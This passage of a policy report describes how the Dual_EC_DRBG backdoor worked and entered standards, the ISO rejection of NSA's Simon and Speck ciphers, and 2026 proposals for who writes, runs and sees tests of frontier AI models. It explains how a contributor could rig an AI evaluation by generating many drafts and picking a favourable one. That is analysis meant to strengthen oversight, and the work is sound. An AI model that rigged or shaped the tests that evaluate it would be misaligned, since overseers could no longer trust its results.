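next state = x(sP)

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ. An attacker who sees one output can try all 65,536 (2¹⁶) values of the missing bits to recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by e gives:

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

This reveals the next state, and with it every later output. A second output, or other data from the same connection, shows which of the 65,536 guesses was right. Outsiders can't calculate e from P and Q, but the designer could have picked e first and used it to make the points. If the generator had removed 128 bits instead of 16, an attacker would have needed up to 2¹²⁸ guesses, which no computer could make.

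#### How it became a standard

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes how the generator Dual_EC_DRBG entered an ISO standard. In 2003 an ISO committee was working on a random-number standard that didn't include it, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that contained Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2005 ISO published a standard that included the generator. A complete draft from a well-resourced member can be hard for a busy committee to reject. The Network's 2026 guidance on AI testing also builds on an American draft, although that draft was open to public comment and a testing method has no obvious place to hide a secret key.

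In 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q came from. A colleague in the standards group replied that Q could have been generated in a way that avoided the problem, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The published documents didn't identify the NSA as the source of the algorithm. In 2006, Norwegian and Dutch researchers showed that the algorithm's output wasn't properly random. Shortening the output would have reduced that fault and closed the back door, but NIST approved the algorithm that June without the change.

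Two Microsoft researchers described the possible back door publicly in 2007. NIST kept the generator because it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) adds that NIST also kept it because the US Defense Department was already using it and because NIST thought a back door unlikely. The standard let users create their own points, but products had to include the NSA's points to pass NIST's certification programme. More than 50 certified products contained the generator, so the programme helped spread the suspect design.

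In September 2013 news organisations reported on NSA memos, leaked by Edward Snowden, that appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. According to Physics World, NIST decided in April 2014 to remove the generator from the standard. The secret number has never become public, so there is no direct proof that the NSA had it.

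NIST asked its advisory committee to review what had gone wrong. One lesson was that NIST should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have a trapdoor, instead of asking whether it thought there was one. The committee said that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary, which would require more cryptographers on its own staff. NIST also began requiring standards to acknowledge all NSA contributions.

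#### ISO's rejection of Simon and Speck

The affair damaged the NSA's later proposals. In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with very little computing power, such as electronic tags. The next year, the American member body proposed them for an ISO/IEC standard on lightweight cryptography. Two of the designers became editors of the project, which put them in charge of answering objections to their own work.

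Designers of a new cipher normally publish a rationale, which explains their choices and the attacks they tried. The NSA didn't supply one until 2017, and critics found that its security section mostly cited outsiders' research. In it, the NSA claimed that every version of the cipher had a safety margin of more than 25%, meaning that known attacks could break fewer than three-quarters of its rounds of scrambling. When experts combined the agency's own figures, about half the versions fell short of that margin. The agency then revised one of the figures. Its editors refused to say whether the NSA knew of any attacks that outsiders hadn't published.

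| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The proposal needed broad agreement, which usually meant at least two-thirds support. It narrowly passed that mark in the second ballot, but the committee decided the opposition was still too serious to go ahead. At a meeting in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue, and four abstained.

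NSA defends the ciphers in its *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper*, which states that the agency knows of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit them, and that more than 70 outside papers support their security. It adds that a majority voted in favour each time and that ISO said its decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security or quality. The rejection was also only partial, since ISO published two standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags in November 2018, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*.

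The ciphers may well be secure, but many delegates couldn't tell, and after Dual_EC_DRBG they were unwilling to trust the NSA's assurances. Foreign governments have the same reason to be cautious about the agency's role in the unpublished American tests of AI models.

### Why contributors with secret interests should explain their choices

An author who can choose freely among many versions of a contribution can rig it without a secret key. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) studies an attacker who knows of a weakness in some elliptic curves and wants one of them to become a standard. How hard this is depends partly on what the public demands before it accepts a curve. The NSA generated some of NIST's recommended curves by putting starting numbers through a one-way function, and NIST couldn't tell its advisory committee how many starting numbers the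 agency had tried. Nobody has found a weakness in these curves, but a better explanation of how they were chosen would have prevented much of the suspicion about them.

The same trick would work on an AI test. Suppose one in 1,000 drafts of the test happens to make a country's own model look much better than its rivals. If the government has software write 1,000 drafts, it has about a 63% chance of finding at least one such draft (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A cryptographic commitment wouldn't reveal this, because the government could choose its favourite draft before publishing the hash.

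A government that contributes a test should explain publicly why it chose the subject, who wrote the tasks, how it selected them and which models it tried them on. It can do this without publishing the tasks. The host can also limit the contributor's control over the final test, for example by asking for 600 tasks and choosing 200 at random. Random selection wouldn't help if all 600 favoured one model, so reviewers from another country should read a sample. The host should require explanations from every contributor, including allies, because requiring them only from rivals would look biased.

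Some tests rely on intelligence that a government can't explain even in outline. Their results can still be useful if they reveal a danger, because another institute can often confirm it from a single transcript or by reproducing the attack. A finding that a model is safe can't be confirmed this way, because it depends on the whole test being thorough and honestly run. Other governments therefore have little reason to accept such a finding from a government that can't explain how it designed the test.

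## Proposed institutions and the role each gives to other governments

In 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies, two groups of governments and several policy researchers proposed new ways to oversee frontier models. Nearly all want outsiders to test the most capable models before release. They differ on who would write and run the tests, who would see the results, who could stop a release and who would pay. The most detailed plans come from Americans or American companies and give other governments little or no role.

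### What the company heads want

#### Hassabis: an American standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. He wants the United States to set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and a federal agency supervises. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. AI companies would provide most of its funding.

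The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for cyber and biological dangers and for signs of deception, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security. It might replace outdated tests every quarter. Once the process had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States.

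Developers would help to design the early tests, so they would know a good deal about them in advance. Hassabis wants the body to write its own held-out tests later. But the early results, which deserve the least trust, would help to show whether the process was good enough to become compulsory.

Hassabis would apply the framework to models from any country, including those with downloadable weights. A French or Chinese developer might therefore need to pass an American test to sell in the United States. The framework would not give the developer's government a seat on the board or the right to propose tests or see the results. Hassabis hopes the American effort will lead to shared international standards, but he doesn't explain how other countries would help write them.

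#### Amodei: compulsory tests and a power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for a law with rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

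This would remove the developer's freedom to refuse a test or ignore a bad result. It would also give the government a regular procedure for checking evidence, which it lacked when it restricted Fable 5 in June. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he doesn't say what they would be.

His threshold has an advantage over Hassabis's benchmarks, because a developer knows before anyone tests the model how much computing power went into training it. However, the threshold could miss a dangerous model that a developer had trained with little computing power, for example by having it imitate a stronger one.

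The comparison with aviation leaves out validation, the step in which other countries check an American certificate before accepting it. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies with compatible standards, whose regulators would learn from each other how to measure risks. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so it could set rules for its own market. He doesn't mention a right to examine another member's unreleased models.

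Parts of this approach could become American law before any international body exists. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Congresswoman Lori Trahan released an updated bill in November that would set a federal minimum for AI legislation. California had proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies.

#### Altman: an international forum led by the United States

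Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants a forum that is international from the start. He proposed it in a Financial Times article of 1 July, which is quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would set standards, analyse models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Government representatives would sit on it alongside independent technical experts and others.

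Of the three company heads, only Altman gives other governments a stated place in the institution. The published quotations don't cover how those governments would vote, who would write and run the tests, or who would pay. Accounts of the membership vary. PYMNTS reported that Altman called for "globally accepted standards for testing" at the G7 summit in June. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters afterwards that the forum would be for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

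Access to the technology would be a powerful reason to join, especially for countries with no frontier developer. But a government that stays only to keep its access has not freely agreed to the rules, one of the warning signs drawn from Buchanan and Keohane's standard of legitimacy. The forum might also be unable to provide the access it promised, because the US government can press a company to limit who gets a model, as it did with GPT-5.6.

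Enforcement would also be difficult. SiliconANGLE points out that the precedents Altman cites regulate aircraft and nuclear plants, which inspectors can physically examine, whereas developers train models in data centres that outsiders can hardly see into.

In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI bases its case for American leadership on resources that no company has, such as classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise on weapons. These would improve the tests but also make the evidence harder to share with foreign members. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, describes American state and federal measures as groundwork for a global framework. If he is right, Americans will have settled many of the rules before other governments join.

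### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House briefly seemed likely to adopt a plan like Hassabis's. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

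The companies went ahead anyway. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to run it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It would reportedly set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify outside auditors. By early December there was no public sign that it had launched.

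Without federal supervision, the Authority would lack an important part of the FINRA model. A broker that ignores FINRA can face action from the government agency that oversees FINRA. Nobody has explained what the Authority could do to an AI company that ignored a bad test result. The Authority would probably have to rely on publicity or expulsion.

Other developers have also objected. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but asks who will write them and who will be allowed to take part, questions that foreign governments could also ask. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

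None of these reports describes a role for foreign governments. A foreign government's AI institute might apply for certification as an auditor, but the companies would then be deciding whether a government was fit to test them. In principle, a private body could share results abroad more freely than a federal one. But its founders would still be American companies, and the dispute over British access showed how much an informal White House request can achieve.

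### Separating the standards, the money and the tests

In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen (formerly the NSA's chief AI officer), Elham Tabassi (formerly NIST's chief AI adviser) and Kat Duffy accept that a FINRA-style body could work. But they expect American allies to be reluctant to let a body that American companies fund set international standards. They compare the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

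Their answer is to split the work into three parts with separate funding:

- **Specifications**, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies would go into these.
- **Infrastructure**, meaning the shared testing tools. Companies could pay for these through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- **Evaluation**, which established public-interest institutions would carry out. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

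Companies would commit money and model access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models they use only internally. A multi-year commitment would be a big improvement on agreements that a company can reconsider before each release, though it wouldn't protect foreign testers from an order by the American government.

The evaluators would report at three levels: public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. Nguyen and colleagues want to define these levels before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. A small group with security clearances would use intelligence to improve the tests, but the government wouldn't write them.

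They also want reserved seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protected funding for tests in areas such as privacy. The seats are the clearest offer to other governments in any of the American plans, but the proposal leaves out what their holders could do. An allied official who saw only the public ratings would know no more than the public. To be useful, a seat should come with a vote on the specifications and access to enough of the confidential findings to warn hospitals or banks at home. Among governments, only allies would get seats, so most countries would still have no voice.

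Nobody has yet offered neutral funding for the specifications. If all the money came from the US government, other countries would have a new reason to doubt the body's independence. Allied governments could share the cost, which would also give them a better claim to their seats.

Nguyen and colleagues advise certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a particular model on a particular day. That makes sense because models change quickly, but a foreign regulator often has to decide about one model, so it would also need that model's latest test results.

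#### Making the standards enforceable

The Brookings commentary agrees that companies shouldn't write the standards alone. It urges the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society take part and the resulting framework is enforceable. Otherwise, it argues, companies will get uniform rules and governments will only appear to have acted.

If the US government refused to enforce a standard, the other G7 governments would have to restrict sales in their own markets, as the EU can already do. The threat of restricted sales would be stronger if several large markets used the same standard at the same time.

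Brookings also wants the standards to cover competition, including other companies' access to models and computing power. These are serious concerns, but negotiating competition rules and safety tests together could delay both. Governments that agree on how to test for biological weapons may well disagree about how to regulate cloud computing.

### What groups of governments have asked for

#### The September call

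On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers published a joint statement, reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first list had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. By the next day it had 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, support verification and call states together when models reach agreed levels of capability.

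Countries that can't test frontier models get more attention in this document than in any of the American plans. Its signatories include Kenya, South Africa, Moldova and Kazakhstan. They direct their demand for mandatory testing at companies, but only a law can make testing mandatory. The EU has part of such a law. Most of the other signatories did not promise to pass one.

At first the list included about half of the Network's ten members, among them Australia, Canada and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on it. A new institution without the United States and China would have no direct authority over the developers of most frontier models, though it could still coordinate tests of open-weight ones.

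#### The Paris Call

Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states, ten companies and four civil society signatories. The later list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine states, including Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Cohere also signed, two months after its chief accused some of the same companies of forming a cartel.

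The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. They recognise that the Network can help make methods and results comparable and available to countries in different regions. The repository could be the most useful part for a government with few testers, because they could see how others had tested a model and would not have to build every tool themselves.

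The commitment on access is much weaker, and the declaration gives no government a new right to run a test. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep that promise and still choose its own testers. Arguably, it could also follow a request from its home government to keep a model from foreigners.

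The declaration asks developers to comply with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". The word "recognized" means that a small country could recognise another government's standard instead of writing its own, which would be a first step towards accepting that government's results. The declaration doesn't require anyone to do so.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, said it is also unclear how the agreement will be enforced. The American and Chinese governments had not signed by then, and neither had Google or Meta. Google is planning the Standards Authority with two companies that did sign, so it may follow different testing rules from those governments agree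 on in Paris.

#### The United Nations and an international agency

All 193 UN members could attend the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also took part. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to include every member state. The dialogue doesn't run tests, but it could host a debate about which harms testers should look for. Another opportunity may come when Britain leads the G20, as its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement then.

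Haydn Belfield, a researcher in AI governance, proposed a stronger institution in 2025. His International AI Agency would check national rules for frontier AI, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear programmes. Countries without certified rules would be barred from importing advanced AI chips. Each government would regulate its own developers.

This could work without sending every model abroad for testing, and unlike the UN dialogue, it includes a penalty, the loss of access to chips. But the penalty depends on the few countries that control the chip supply, above all the United States. It would put little pressure on the United States itself, and it would weaken as China made better chips. Countries with few regulators might also lose access to chips because they couldn't meet the standard, even if no company there was building a frontier model. They would need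 help and time to comply.

### What the proposals offer China

China's role varies widely between the proposals. Under Hassabis's plan, Chinese developers could face American tests in which their government had no say. Amodei would deny advanced chips to adversaries and tighten controls on China, though he hopes the whole world will eventually meet the coalition's standards and join. Altman cites the nuclear agency, which worked even while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals, so his proposal may leave room for rivals. Lehane refers to democratic countries, which suggests that China would be excluded. A UN institution would include China, and the Paris Call is open to new signatories.

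Talks between the United States and China have not yet produced a testing agreement. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that the countries should keep AI under human control.

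An incident channel could stop a dangerous failure from becoming a political crisis, but it helps only after something has gone wrong. The two governments could add a modest testing project without exchanging secrets. For example, each could run the same public tests on the same open-weight model and compare the results. CAISI already tests Chinese models with public weights, so this would reveal little that the two sides couldn't already find out.

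### Comparing the proposals

The table covers the plans that deal directly with testing frontier models. "Not stated" means the published proposal, or the reporting on it, leaves the question open.

| Proposal | Who writes and runs the tests | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release | Who pays | Role for other governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: US standards body | The body, at first consulting developers; federal agencies help with security tests | Not stated | Nobody at first; later the body could keep a failed model off the US market | Mostly companies | None stated |
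| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The Authority sets standards and certifies outside auditors | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |
| Altman: international forum | The forum sets standards; testers not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but members must follow the rules to get access | Not stated | Seats in a forum led by the US |
| Amodei: testing law | A government agency or authorised private testers | The government, as a basis for its decision | The US government | Not stated | Their own compatible rules, within a coalition |
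| Nguyen and colleagues: separated functions | Public-interest institutions test against independent specifications | Public, developer and classified levels | Not stated | Companies for shared tools; neutral funders for specifications | Reserved seats for allies |
| September call | Companies and qualified evaluators | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Not stated | Not stated | Common standards; access to trusted evaluation in every region |
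| Paris Call | Developers and independent evaluators, within a common framework | The public sees non-sensitive findings | Not stated, but national authorities oversee compliance | Not stated | A common framework and shared repository |

### Whether an outside government could get its test run

The central bank with 300 tasks on mobile-payment fraud is a useful test case for these designs. Its country has no AI institute or frontier developer and is not an American ally. The bank wants someone to run the tasks on an unreleased model and send back the transcripts.

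Hassabis's body could choose to run a country's payment-fraud tests, since he wants outside auditors to help develop new tests. But it would not have to, and a test about one country's payment system would compete with tests for biological weapons. Under Amodei's law, fraud would probably fall outside the four risks that could justify blocking a model, though an authorised tester might still run the tests for a fee if the developer agreed. In the design by Nguyen and colleagues, the country would need an ally or a public-interest group to take up its request.

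The country could make the case directly in Altman's forum, if allowed to join. The September signatories come closest to supporting what the central bank wants, because they call for trusted evaluation in every region, but they have no body that could carry it out. The Paris Call could help the bank find methods and perhaps a partner in the Network, though that partner would still need the developer's permission.

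None of the seven gives this government a right to have its test run. Any of them could add that right without giving every country a vote on releases. A public rule could require the designated testers to accept a sound test from any government, set aside part of their budget for such tests, and give written reasons when they refuse a test. The government would receive the transcripts from its own test and decide what its banks should do.

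The rule would have to bind the home state as well as the developer, or the US government could stop the testers from sending results abroad. It would also have to apply before release. Otherwise, the central bank would have to wait until customers could use the model.
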